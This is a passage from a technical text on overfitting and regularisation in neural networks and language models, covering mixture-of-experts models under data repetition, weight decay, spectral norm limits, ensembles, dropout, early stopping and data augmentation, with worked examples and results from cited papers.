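Many recent language models save computation with a mixture of experts. In each layer, parallel subnetworks called experts replace one large block, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model then has many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried such layers in TRM and saw accuracy on new puzzles fall sharply.

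Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models that have the same number of active parameters (80 million, 200 million or 1 billion). Within each comparison, they trained every model on the same total number of tokens, but some runs used fewer unique tokens and repeated them for more epochs. At 80 million active parameters, eight epochs did little harm to dense models, while the mixtures began to degrade at four. The mixtures kept their advantage over dense models up to 16 epochs but had lost it by 32.

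The next table gives averages over five runs of the 80-million models. The mixture has 244 million parameters in total and 64 experts per layer, four of which process each token.

| Model | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 4.57 | 4.81 |
| Dense | 32 | 4.27 | 5.48 |
| Mixture | 1 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| Mixture | 32 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

The mixture fitted its repeated text far more closely than the dense model, but its loss on new text rose by 1.86, about 2.8 times the dense model's rise of 0.67. The mixture has about three times as many total parameters, so this ratio is roughly what a penalty proportional to total N implies, although the simple formula with P = 0.023 overstates both rises by nearly a factor of two. The other runs also indicate that the harm from repetition depends on total parameters. More experts, or larger ones, made repetition more harmful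 even though the number of active parameters stayed the same. Repetition harmed a dense model with 194 million parameters about as much as mixtures with 158 and 244 million in total.

When Jha and colleagues gave the 80-million models four times as many tokens, the damage from repetition looked much the same. Under the simplest form of the penalty, it should have fallen to about a quarter at a given number of epochs. They also found that the loss on new text peaks at some number of repeats and then falls again, which no version of the penalty can produce.

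Jha and colleagues' explanation for the extra damage starts with the router. Every 200 training steps, they checked whether each token still went to the same top expert. Agreement rose from chance, about 2%, at the start to 60% after a tenth of training and more than 95% by the end. Each expert therefore trains on a small, nearly fixed share of the tokens, which it sees again and again when the data is repeated. To measure how specialised the experts had become, they switched off one expert at a time. Going from 1 epoch to 32 raised the resulting loss by a factor of 1.1 in a model with 16 experts per layer and 2.3 in a model with 128.

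Dropout, which switches off random units during training, recovered much of the performance lost at high repetition and made the model less dependent on any single expert. With strong enough dropout, mixtures beat dense models even at 64 epochs. Dropout made results worse when there was little repetition, and no method matched training on unique text. Jha and colleagues infer that the functions the experts learn matter more than the fixed routing, because dropout helped without making routing less fixed. The inference is shaky because they describe routing under dropout at 64 epochs as less fixed in the main text but more fixed in an appendix.

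Weight decay made no measurable difference in their experiments, but they tried strengths only up to 0.4. Lovelace and colleagues found that P was already 44% lower at 0.5, so the narrow range may partly explain the conflict.

### Diffusion models and what counts as harm

Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to restore tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same masked passage twice.

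Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained autoregressive and diffusion language models on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs. The autoregressive models got worse on every evaluation as they grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and a mixture of experts with 8 billion total and 1 billion active parameters did worst. Diffusion models improved with size over the same range. Randomly masking some of the input tokens helped the autoregressive models, but they still did much worse than the diffusion models.

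Diffusion models also overfit eventually. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, Ni and colleagues found that the loss on new text began to rise when the model was large enough and the text scarce enough. Larger models reached that point after fewer epochs, and more unique text delayed it, as in autoregressive models. Although diffusion models resist overfitting, they need at least 100 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to reach their best performance.

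The models could remain capable even as their loss on new text rose. Ni and colleagues followed an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters through 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored it on multiple-choice questions. After the loss on new text began to rise, the loss on wrong answers rose faster than the loss on right answers. For example, if the right answer's loss goes from 2.0 to 2.5 while a wrong answer's goes from 2.5 to 3.5, the model has become worse at predicting text but better at choosing between the two answers. They suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some passages, which raises the loss without changing the ranking of the options.

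Ability does decline, but later, at around 192 epochs in a diffusion model trained on 500 million tokens. Until then, whether a model has overfitted depends on which error its users care about. Most of the evidence on repetition uses loss. Lovelace and colleagues found that their recommended models again did better on 19 downstream tasks, but they scored those tasks by loss too. Jha and colleagues measured accuracy, but most of their models scored so close to chance that their accuracy could hardly fall.

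## Weight decay, sparsity and limits on weight norms

The norm-based bounds suggest limiting overfitting by keeping the weights small during training. The oldest method is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates that fit the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

### What weight decay keeps

Near a minimum, a smooth loss is roughly quadratic. With a suitable choice of axes it splits into independent directions, each with its own term:

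loss = ½ h (w − w*)²

Here w is the position along one direction and w* is the value that minimises the training loss. The curvature h measures how fast the loss rises on either side of w*, so a large h means that the data determine the value well. Weight decay of strength a adds ½ a w². The minimum is now where the pull of the data, h(w* − w), balances the pull towards zero, aw, which gives

w = h/(h + a) · w*

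Take four directions with curvatures 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and let a = 0.1. They keep 99%, 91%, 50% and 9% of their unpenalised values. The sum of these fractions is the effective number of parameters, here about 2.5 out of 4. In linear regression the sum has a concrete meaning. If one training label rises by 1, the model's prediction for that example rises by some fraction of 1, and these fractions add up to 2.5 over all the examples. (Curth and colleagues' measure squares the fractions and would give about 2.1 on the training inputs.)

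The shrinking helps when the true coefficient is small relative to the noise in its estimate, and hurts when it is large. For example, in a regression with 1,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the unpenalized estimate of the coefficient in the flattest direction has a variance of 1/(nh) = 0.1. If the true coefficient is 0.1, decay cuts the expected squared error from 0.1 to 0.009. If it is 1, decay raises the error to 0.83, because it removes about nine-tenths of the coefficient.

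The best penalty strength for one direction is σ²/(nw²), where σ² is the noise variance and w is the true coefficient. If N coefficients share a fixed sum of squares, this formula gives the best ridge penalty of Nakkiran and colleagues. That penalty is proportional to the number of parameters per example, N/n, because the loss here is averaged over the n examples.

In norm-based generalization bounds, weight decay affects the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor reduces the margins in proportion to that product, so a bound that depends on the ratio of the two stays the same. Decay improves such a bound only when it shrinks weights that contribute little to the margins.

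### Decoupled decay in AdamW

With plain gradient descent, adding an L2 penalty of ½a times the sum of the squared weights to the loss is the same as multiplying each weight by 1 − ηa at every step, where η is the learning rate. The two differ under Adam, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with larger gradients decay less. For example, if two weights both equal 1, a is 0.1, and their typical gradients are 10 and 1, the penalty shrinks the first by about 0.01η per step and the second by about 0.1η.

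AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed, leaves the penalty out of the loss and instead shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηa, in a separate operation at each step. This also changes where training settles. If Adam divides a weight's gradient by d, the quadratic example gives h/(h + ad) instead of h/(h + a). For a weight with typical gradients of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 in AdamW acts like an L2 penalty of only 0.0001, so decay strengths above 1 can be reasonable in AdamW. In networks with normalisation layers, decay also changes how large each step is relative to the weights.

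### Setting weights to zero

An L1 penalty adds b times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pulls each weight towards zero with constant strength b, whereas the L2 pull weakens as the weight shrinks. On the quadratic loss, the L1 penalty moves each weight from w* towards zero by b/h, stopping if it reaches zero. With b = 0.1 and every w* equal to 1, the weights in the four directions end at 0.99, 0.9, 0 and 0. The L2 penalty would leave the last two at 0.5 and 0.09.

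Limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights in each layer also limits the path norm. Under this limit, Trauger and Tewari's generalization bound for Transformers does not depend on sequence length. Gradient descent rarely sets weights exactly to zero, so engineers usually make networks sparse by pruning. They delete the smallest weights after training, retrain the rest, and often repeat the cycle.

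Pruning reduces capacity less than the number of deleted weights suggests. Deleting 90% of a million weights in a ten-layer network cuts N L log N by a factor of about 12, but this reduction applies only if the weights are chosen without using the data. Pruning chooses them after training, so the hypothesis class includes every possible set of 100,000 remaining weights. It takes about 470,000 bits to specify which weights remain and 3.2 million bits to store their 32-bit values. With 50,000 examples, the finite-class bound falls from about 1,490 percentage points to about 500. The remaining weights are also almost enough to memorise the data, since the construction of Zhang and colleagues fits any labelling of CIFAR-10 with 102,352 weights.

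Pruning alone does not reduce the Frobenius norm much. If a layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest 10% hold 44% of the squared total, so deleting the rest lowers the norm by only a third. Path norms fall much further, because deleting a weight removes every path through it. In the ResNet18 experiment of Gonon and colleagues, the path norm was still about 10¹⁷ after pruning.

### Capping the norms

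Weight decay shrinks every weight at each update, while a norm limit takes effect only when the weights reach it. The max-norm constraint, for example, rescales a unit's incoming weight vector to length c whenever an update makes it longer. The limit applies to each unit separately, so a layer of 1,000 units with c = 1 can still have a Frobenius norm of about 32, and a spectral norm just as large if all the units' weight vectors point in the same direction. This is why, as Neyshabur and colleagues found, per-unit limits do not control capacity in networks of three or more layers.

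Spectral normalisation limits the norm of the whole matrix. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. This gives an estimate of the spectral norm, and the matrix is divided by that estimate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of controlling weight norms, including two of their own. Their spectral cap lowers any singular value above a limit to that limit and leaves the others almost unchanged. Their spectral hammer sets only the largest singular value to the limit. The table shows the result of applying one step of each method, with a limit of 1, to a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 0.5.

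| Method | Singular values afterwards | Frobenius norm ÷ spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 1% | 3.96, 1.98, 0.495 | 1.13 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.125 | 1.13 |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Spectral cap | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.50 |

The covering-number bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky multiplies the layers' spectral norms by a factor that grows with the ratio of each layer's (2,1) norm to its spectral norm. Spectral normalisation shrinks the product and leaves the ratio unchanged. Capping the singular values shrinks the product equally but raises the ratio, because it leaves the smaller singular values unchanged. The bound for a wide network can therefore stay vacuous even with every spectral norm capped at 1.

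### Muon and enforced Lipschitz bounds

Muon is a recent optimiser that sets all the singular values of its update to about 1 before multiplying by the learning rate η, so no step can raise a layer's spectral norm by more than η. With decoupled weight decay of strength a, a spectral norm of s becomes at most (1 − ηa)s + η after one step. The decay balances the largest possible increase at s = 1/a, and each step multiplies any excess above 1/a by at most 1 − ηa.

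*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with decay solves a constrained problem, minimising the loss over matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1/a. The norm limit holds for any optimiser whose updates have bounded norm, although other optimisers may not find the best point inside it. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises a similar result that Sfyraki and Wang reached by another route. They show that Muon with decay is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for constrained problems. Each step moves the weights part of the way towards the extreme point of the allowed set that lies furthest in the direction of the negative gradient. A weighted average of two allowed matrices is also allowed, so the weights never leave the set.

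With weight decay a, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, limits each entry to 1/a, but a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with entries of that size can have a spectral norm of 1,000/a. Muon limits the spectral norm itself to 1/a, but even this limit is loose at ordinary decay strengths. A decay of 0.1 allows each layer a spectral norm of 10, so the product over ten layers can reach 10¹⁰.

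In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare's text, Newhouse and colleagues found that weight decay and spectral normalisation reached lower loss with a lower Lipschitz bound under Muon than under AdamW. Two of their CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 45% accurate, but the one trained with Muon and a spectral cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The Muon classifier also kept more of its accuracy on images altered to cause misclassification.

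Limiting a Transformer's weight matrices is not enough, because its residual connections can still double the distance between two inputs at every layer. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum x + F(x) with a weighted average of x and F(x), changed the scaling inside attention, and removed the normalisation layers. They trained models with 145 million parameters on web text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly.

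| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Correct predictions | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the ordinary model took four times as many tokens and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to give any useful guarantee. The small activations suggest that the network operates far from the bound's worst case. The limits stabilised training, since the same modified network diverged without them. But the experiment provides little evidence about overfitting, because its corpus was larger than any run needed and no model had to train on the same text twice. On the much smaller Shakespeare text, a Transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not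 have been well tuned.

### Strong decay on scarce text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a language model can become when the text is fixed and computing power is unlimited. They trained models of 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, and overfitting was their main obstacle.

In the standard recipe, weight decay was kept at the usual 0.1, and the learning rate and number of epochs were tuned for each model size. Going from the smallest model to the largest lowered the loss on new text by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. When every model trained for four epochs, training loss fell steadily as model size increased, but the loss on new text rose.

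The reversal between the two largest models is small, about 0.02 or less, but it appeared at all four amounts of text Kim and colleagues tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the 1.4-billion model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, while the 600-million model has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They noticed this difference in shape only after most of the runs had finished. They doubt it matters much, since stronger weight decay was enough to put the larger model ahead.

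In the regularised recipe they tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. They kept changing one setting at a time until no neighbouring value gave a better model. The loss then fell with every increase in size and closely followed

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The last column of the table is calculated from this formula.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs | Loss from the formula |
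|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 3.47 |

The best loss under the standard recipe was 3.75. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. Their learning rate starts near 0.001 and falls to zero over about 6,000 steps. With this much decay, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value, whereas with a decay of 0.1 it would keep nearly three-quarters.

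The asymptote of 3.43 is an estimate for an infinitely large model. A formula with three fitted constants can easily match four data points, so a good fit is weak evidence for the estimate. However, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within about 0.04 of that limit, and repeating the fits with three random seeds moved the estimates by at most 0.02. The standard recipe would need an estimated 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43, and 2.09 times as much to match the trained 1.4-billion-parameter model.

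As the regression formula predicts, the best decay rose with model size and fell as text was added. It stayed near 0.8 when both grew in proportion. It rose more slowly with model size than the formula implies, though, since nine times as many parameters needed only four times the decay. When the smallest model's decay of 0.8 was reused at every size, loss again failed to fall steadily with size. This agrees with the theorem on ridge regression that a larger model never hurts if the penalty is tuned optimally.

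Kim and colleagues also found that training and validation loss fell much more slowly at first with strong decay than with ordinary decay, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. Comparing the two runs halfway through would therefore have favored the wrong one.

### Averaging several models

Strong weight decay limits how much a single model overfits, while an ensemble averages several models that overfit in different ways. Kim and colleagues trained K models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, then averaged the logarithms of their predicted probabilities. With models of 300 million parameters, the loss fell roughly as 1/K towards 3.34, below the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Three models were enough to bring the loss below 3.43.

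Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay made each model worse individually but improved the ensemble. One such model alone scored 3.71, compared with 3.57 for a 300-million-parameter model tuned to work by itself, but the ensemble's asymptote fell to 3.27. Averaging cancels some of the noise that each model has fitted, so less weight decay is needed. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Training the models separately does seem to matter, since ten models trained jointly as one network beat a single model by only 0.02.

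Increasing both the size and the number of ensemble members gave an estimated limit of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That figure is an extrapolation from another extrapolation. The best ensemble actually built, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, set aside until the recipes were settled, it beat the best model trained with ordinary decay by about 9%.

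An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to run as one network, but a single network can be trained to nearly match its loss. Eight 300-million-parameter models with a combined loss of 3.32 generated new text, and a fresh model of the same size, trained on nine parts of that text to one part of the original, reached a loss of 3.36. The best weight decay for this student was 0.1 again, because the billions of additional training tokens made the heavy decay unnecessary.

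### What strong decay costs

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing weight decay. They trained 1-billion-parameter autoregressive and masked diffusion models on either 96 billion different tokens read once or 1 billion tokens read 96 times. With fresh text, neither kind of model benefited from decay, and both converged faster without it. With repeated text, removing decay severely worsened the autoregressive models' validation loss and benchmark scores. It barely affected the diffusion models, whose changing masks already hinder memorising, though they still finished slightly better with decay.

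Weight decay is useful for more than reducing overfitting. Without it, the weights grew in every experiment. Very large weights can produce scores that the 16-bit number format used in training stores with low precision, so Ni and colleagues recommend monitoring weight norms even where decay does not improve the loss.

In the scaling laws that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to runs that saw each piece of text only once, a weight decay of 1.0 gives a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. For a model of 250 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens, their fitted constants give a perplexity of 19.6 with a decay of 1.0 and 16.8 with 0.1. The loss that would remain even with unlimited data and parameters is also about 0.2 higher with the stronger decay. They interpret this as a sign that strong decay reduces what a model of a given size can represent, which in the quadratic example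 corresponds to shrinking directions that carry real signal.

When a model rereads its text, strong weight decay eventually helps more than it hurts because it reduces the penalty from repetition. With 500 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, ordinary and strong decay performed almost equally, with perplexities of 18.52 and 18.75. With three times the compute, strong decay was clearly better, at 16.63 against 18.16. This may not hold for pretrained models. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, reading the text several times helped, but extra weight decay did not.

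## Dropout, early stopping and data augmentation

Weight decay acts directly on the weights. Dropout adds noise to the activations, early stopping ends training before the weights converge, and data augmentation alters the training examples. These last three methods don't shrink the architecture's hypothesis class. In linear regression, dropout and early stopping are closely related to weight decay.

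### Dropout in training and at test time

For each training example, dropout keeps each unit in a layer with probability q and sets the others to zero. It divides the remaining activations by q, so the next layer receives the same total on average as it would without dropout. With q = 0.5, activations of 2, 0, 1 and 3 might become 4, 0, 0 and 6. Training computes the loss of this thinned network and adjusts the weights that took part. At test time the network uses every unit, without the division. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) multiplied the weights by q at test time instead of dividing activations during training, which is equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights change to match.

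Srivastava and colleagues designed dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which units correct one another's mistakes in ways that only work on the training data. Because dropout removes units at random during training, each unit has to be useful in many combinations. Dropout can also be seen as training a huge number of thinned networks that share weights, then using the full network to approximate their average. The approximation is inexact because the ReLU is nonlinear. If a unit's input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its average output is 0.5, but the ReLU of the average input is 0. The approximation still works well on MNIST digits, where Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 sampled networks to match it.

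On the same digits, a network with three hidden layers got 1.62% of test images wrong with weight decay, 1.25% with dropout and weight decay, and 1.05% with dropout and a max-norm constraint. Dropout gave no improvement with only 100 or 500 training digits, because the network could memorise those despite the noise. The gain grew with more data, then shrank once there was enough to make overfitting a minor problem. Training with dropout took two to three times as long. Srivastava and colleagues also recommend making each layer about 1/q times as wide to compensate for the dropped units.

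### The penalty hidden in the noise

For linear regression, one can work out exactly what dropout does on average. Let x_ij be feature j of example i, and let the mask m_ij be 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The prediction for example i is then

Σ_j w_j x_ij m_ij / q

The factor m_ij/q has an average of 1 and an average square of 1/q, so its variance is 1/q − 1, or (1 − q)/q. The prediction therefore keeps its noise-free average, and because the masks are independent its variance is (1 − q)/q times Σ_j w_j² x_ij². The expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Adding up the n examples gives

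expected loss = Σ_i (y_i − Σ_j w_j x_ij)² + ((1 − q)/q) Σ_j w_j² ‖x_j‖²

where ‖x_j‖² = Σ_i x_ij² is the squared norm of column j. The factor (1 − q)/q is 0.25 at q = 0.8, 1 at q = 0.5 and 4 at q = 0.2.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe this as ridge regression on normalised columns. Because of the normalisation, measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres leaves the dropout penalty unchanged. Changing the units this way divides the feature's weight by 100, which cuts an ordinary weight-decay penalty on it by a factor of 10,000. If the columns are uncorrelated, dropout shrinks every weight to exactly q times its unpenalised value, however well the data determine it, whereas weight decay mostly shrinks the weights that the data determine poorly.

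Dropout shrinks the combined weight of redundant features less than it shrinks the weight of a single feature. With q = 0.5, a single feature keeps half of its unpenalised weight, while ten identical copies with equal weights together keep 91%. This is a simple case in which the argument about co-adaptation can be worked out exactly.

In classification, dropout's penalty differs from weight decay. Wager and colleagues show that it only lightly penalizes features that are usually zero but highly informative when present, since dropping a zero changes nothing. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, prove that for linear classifiers the penalty can fall as a weight grows, and in some cases stays bounded however large the weights become, so dropout does not reliably keep weights small.

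### What the Rademacher analyses prove

The best-known capacity results on dropout assume that the weights are small. In *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao and Zhou (2014) bound the Rademacher complexity of networks with k hidden layers, inputs of bounded norm, a Lipschitz activation that maps 0 to 0, and a limit on each unit's incoming weights. Dropping either units (inputs and hidden units) or individual weights multiplies their bound by q^((k+1)/2), where q is the probability of keeping a unit or weight. Dropping both multiplies it by q^(k+1). With nine hidden layers and q = 0.5, the first factor is 1/32.

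The exponential reduction depends on Gao and Zhou keeping the masks on when they measure error on new data and not dividing the surviving activations by q. In a ReLU network, dividing by q would multiply the output by 1/q for each of the k + 1 masked layers, turning the factor of 1/32 into 32. The theorem is correct, but much of the reduction comes from dropout shrinking the signal while the limits on the weights stay fixed.

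Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, introduced the variant that drops individual weights. Their complexity bound covers a network with one DropConnect layer between a feature extractor and the final classifier, with limits on the weights of that layer and the classifier. They state that complexity is proportional to q, the share of weights kept, but their proof seems to support only √q. One step bounds the length of a vector after a share 1 − q of its entries has been set to zero, and that length is proportional to √q. At q = 0.5, complexity would therefore fall by 29% instead of 50%. Gao and Zhou also get √q for a network without hidden layers.

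Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, object that dropout does not enforce the weight limits these theorems assume. They construct inputs on which a single ReLU unit has a dropout penalty of at most 1 and a weight vector as long as one likes. This is possible because the unit is almost always off. They therefore start from the penalty itself. In a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss, averaging over the masks adds

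((1 − q)/q) Σ_j ‖u_j‖² a_j²

where u_j is the vector of weights leaving hidden unit j and a_j² is the unit's average squared activation. This is the regression formula with hidden units in place of input columns. A low value limits the sum of ‖u_j‖ a_j over the units, and for networks with one output their bound on the Rademacher complexity is proportional to that sum.

The theorem assumes that no ReLU unit destroys more than a set share of the signal it receives, which is a condition on the data rather than the weights. If the sum is 1, each unit keeps at least half the signal, and the inputs are 784-pixel images, then 50,000 examples give a complexity of at most 0.35. That is below the trivial value of 1 but still large. For a fixed penalty, the sum can also grow with the square root of the width. When Arora and colleagues trained such networks to tell 4s from 7s, more dropout gave a smaller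 generalisation gap at every width, and ranking the dropout rates by the bound gave the correct order.

### Skipping whole layers

Stochastic depth applies the idea of dropout to layers. A residual block computes x + F(x), so training can skip it by passing on x alone. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) randomly chose which blocks to skip for each batch. The probability of keeping a block fell linearly from 1 near the input to 0.5 at the last block, because later layers depend on the earlier ones. In a 110-layer ResNet, about 40 of the 54 blocks were active at a time, and training took 25% less time. At test time every block is active, and F(x) is multiplied by the probability that the block was kept during training.

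The test case for overfitting is the 1,202-layer ResNet, which did worse on CIFAR-10 than the 110-layer version. When Huang and colleagues reran the comparison, the deeper network again did slightly worse, with a test error of 6.67% against 6.41%. Stochastic depth lowered both errors, and the deeper network then did better, with 4.91% against 5.25%.

This supports the view that the original network had overfitted, but does not prove it, because skipping blocks also makes optimisation easier. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to larger gradients in the first layers throughout training. Stochastic depth did not help a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has far more data to fit (21.98% error against 21.78% without it). Ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement on the 110-layer network, which already used normalisation layers.

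### Early stopping as weight decay

Training usually starts from small weights and moves away from them gradually, so stopping early leaves the weights closer to the start. On the quadratic loss ½h(w − w*)², a gradient step of size s moves w by sh(w* − w). Each step therefore multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − sh. Starting from zero, the weight after t steps is

w = (1 − (1 − sh)^t) · w*

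Under early stopping, weights along directions of high curvature h approach their optimum quickly, while those along flat directions barely move. After t steps of size s, a weight along a flat direction has covered a fraction of about s·t·h of the distance to its optimum. Weight decay of strength a keeps a fraction of about h/a of the optimal value, so the two agree when a = 1/(s·t). The table uses 1,000 steps of size 0.01, which corresponds to a decay of 0.1. The last column gives the decay that would match early stopping exactly in each direction.

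| Curvature h | Share of w* after 1,000 steps | Share of w* with decay 0.1 | Exactly matching decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 99% | about 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9% | 0.095 |

Early stopping thus shrinks the coefficients slightly less in well-determined directions, and it leaves 2.7 effective parameters where decay leaves 2.5. No single decay strength reproduces it in every direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, with very small steps and the matching a = 1/(st), the expected error in the coefficients is still at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the features. When both methods are tuned optimally and the true coefficients favour no direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

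Early stopping takes less compute than weight decay because a single run passes through every strength of regularisation, whereas weight decay needs a separate run for each. The exact formula relating the two methods holds only for quadratic losses. In a deep network the curvature changes during training, and stopping early keeps the weights near their random starting values, not near zero.

### Deciding when to stop

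Training error usually keeps falling, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop. The standard method is to hold out a validation set. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, measured the error on the other 5,000 during training, and reported the test error at the epoch with the lowest validation error. Engineers often end the run once the validation error has not improved for a set number of epochs.

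Picking the best of many epochs makes the validation error a slightly low estimate of the true error, so a separate test set is still necessary. With 5,000 validation images and a 5% risk of failure, the finite-class bound puts a single network's true error at most 1.7 points above its validation error. For the best of 500 epochs, the limit rises to 3.0 points, though the real effect is usually smaller because neighbouring epochs give similar networks.

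Holding out examples also leaves fewer for training. In their digit experiments, Srivastava and colleagues used 10,000 held-out images to choose the settings, then trained again on all 60,000 for a fixed number of updates. They had set up dropout so that early stopping was unnecessary.

Arora and colleagues compared dropout and early stopping on ten million film ratings. Their model gives every user and film a vector and predicts a rating from the product of the two vectors. Dropout removes random positions from both. They gave early stopping an unfair advantage by choosing the stopping point that worked best on the test set. The table lists the root-mean-square error on new ratings.

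| Vector length | No regularisation, end of training | No regularisation, best moment | Dropout, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.777 |

Early stopping recovered most of the performance lost to overfitting. Dropout performed even better, except in the smallest model, which performed best with a higher q.

### What stopping early can miss

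Training may still produce a better network after validation error starts to rise. This can happen with double descent in training time, and with the strong weight decay used by Kim and colleagues, which brought most of its improvement near the end of a run.

Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, is an extreme case of delayed generalisation. They trained small Transformers on part of the table for operations such as division modulo 97 and tested them on the missing entries. The networks fitted the training entries almost perfectly within about 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising until around 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy on the missing entries only after nearly a million. Anyone who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Weight decay was among the changes that helped most. A common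 explanation is that memorising is quick but needs large weights, so weight decay slowly pushes the network towards the rule, which needs smaller ones. These tables are free of noise and follow an exact rule, and it is unclear how often anything similar happens with ordinary data.

The best time to stop also depends on the validation measure, and stopping at the lowest validation loss can end training too soon. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an autoregressive language model with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Its loss on held-out text began to rise after about 10,000 steps, but its scores on multiple-choice tests did not decline until about step 30,000.

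When computing power allows, it is safer to keep training and save the best version along the way, though this doesn't determine how long to train.

### Augmentation adds constraints

Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. Flipping a CIFAR-10 image left to right and shifting it by up to four pixels in each direction gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions, and each epoch uses one chosen at random. Augmentation leaves the hypothesis class and its pseudo-dimension unchanged but shrinks the set of functions that fit the training data, because a function must now label every version correctly.

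The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits a single training example, (1, 0) with the label 1, whenever w₁ = 1, whatever w₂ is. Adding a shifted copy, (0, 1), with the same label also requires w₂ = 1, which leaves only one fit. The copy rules out fits that depend on the object's position, but it is not an independent example, so 162 versions of 50,000 images do not count as 8.1 million images in any of the bounds.

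Data augmentation helps only if the altered images still match their labels. Flipping an image preserves the label of a car but not of a 3, so Wan and colleagues did not flip the images when they trained on house numbers. They also found that cropping and flipping made performance worse on photographs of small physical models against cluttered backgrounds.

When the constraint suits the data, it can help more than any method in this section. The table shows test errors on CIFAR-10 for the 110-layer ResNet of Huang and colleagues.

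| | No augmentation | Flips and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All layers active | 13.63% | 6.41% |
| Stochastic depth | 11.66% | 5.25% |

Dropout can reduce error further when combined with data augmentation, but the added benefit is sometimes small. On MNIST, Wan and colleagues found that dropout lowered the error of a convolutional network from 0.77% to 0.59% without augmentation and from 0.50% to 0.39% with random crops. When they also rotated and rescaled the digits, dropout lowered the error only from 0.30% to 0.28%, a difference of two images out of 10,000.

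Dropout on the inputs is a form of data augmentation, since it trains the model on copies of each example with some features removed and the label unchanged. In linear regression, this augmentation is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights, when averaged over the random removals.

### Masking words

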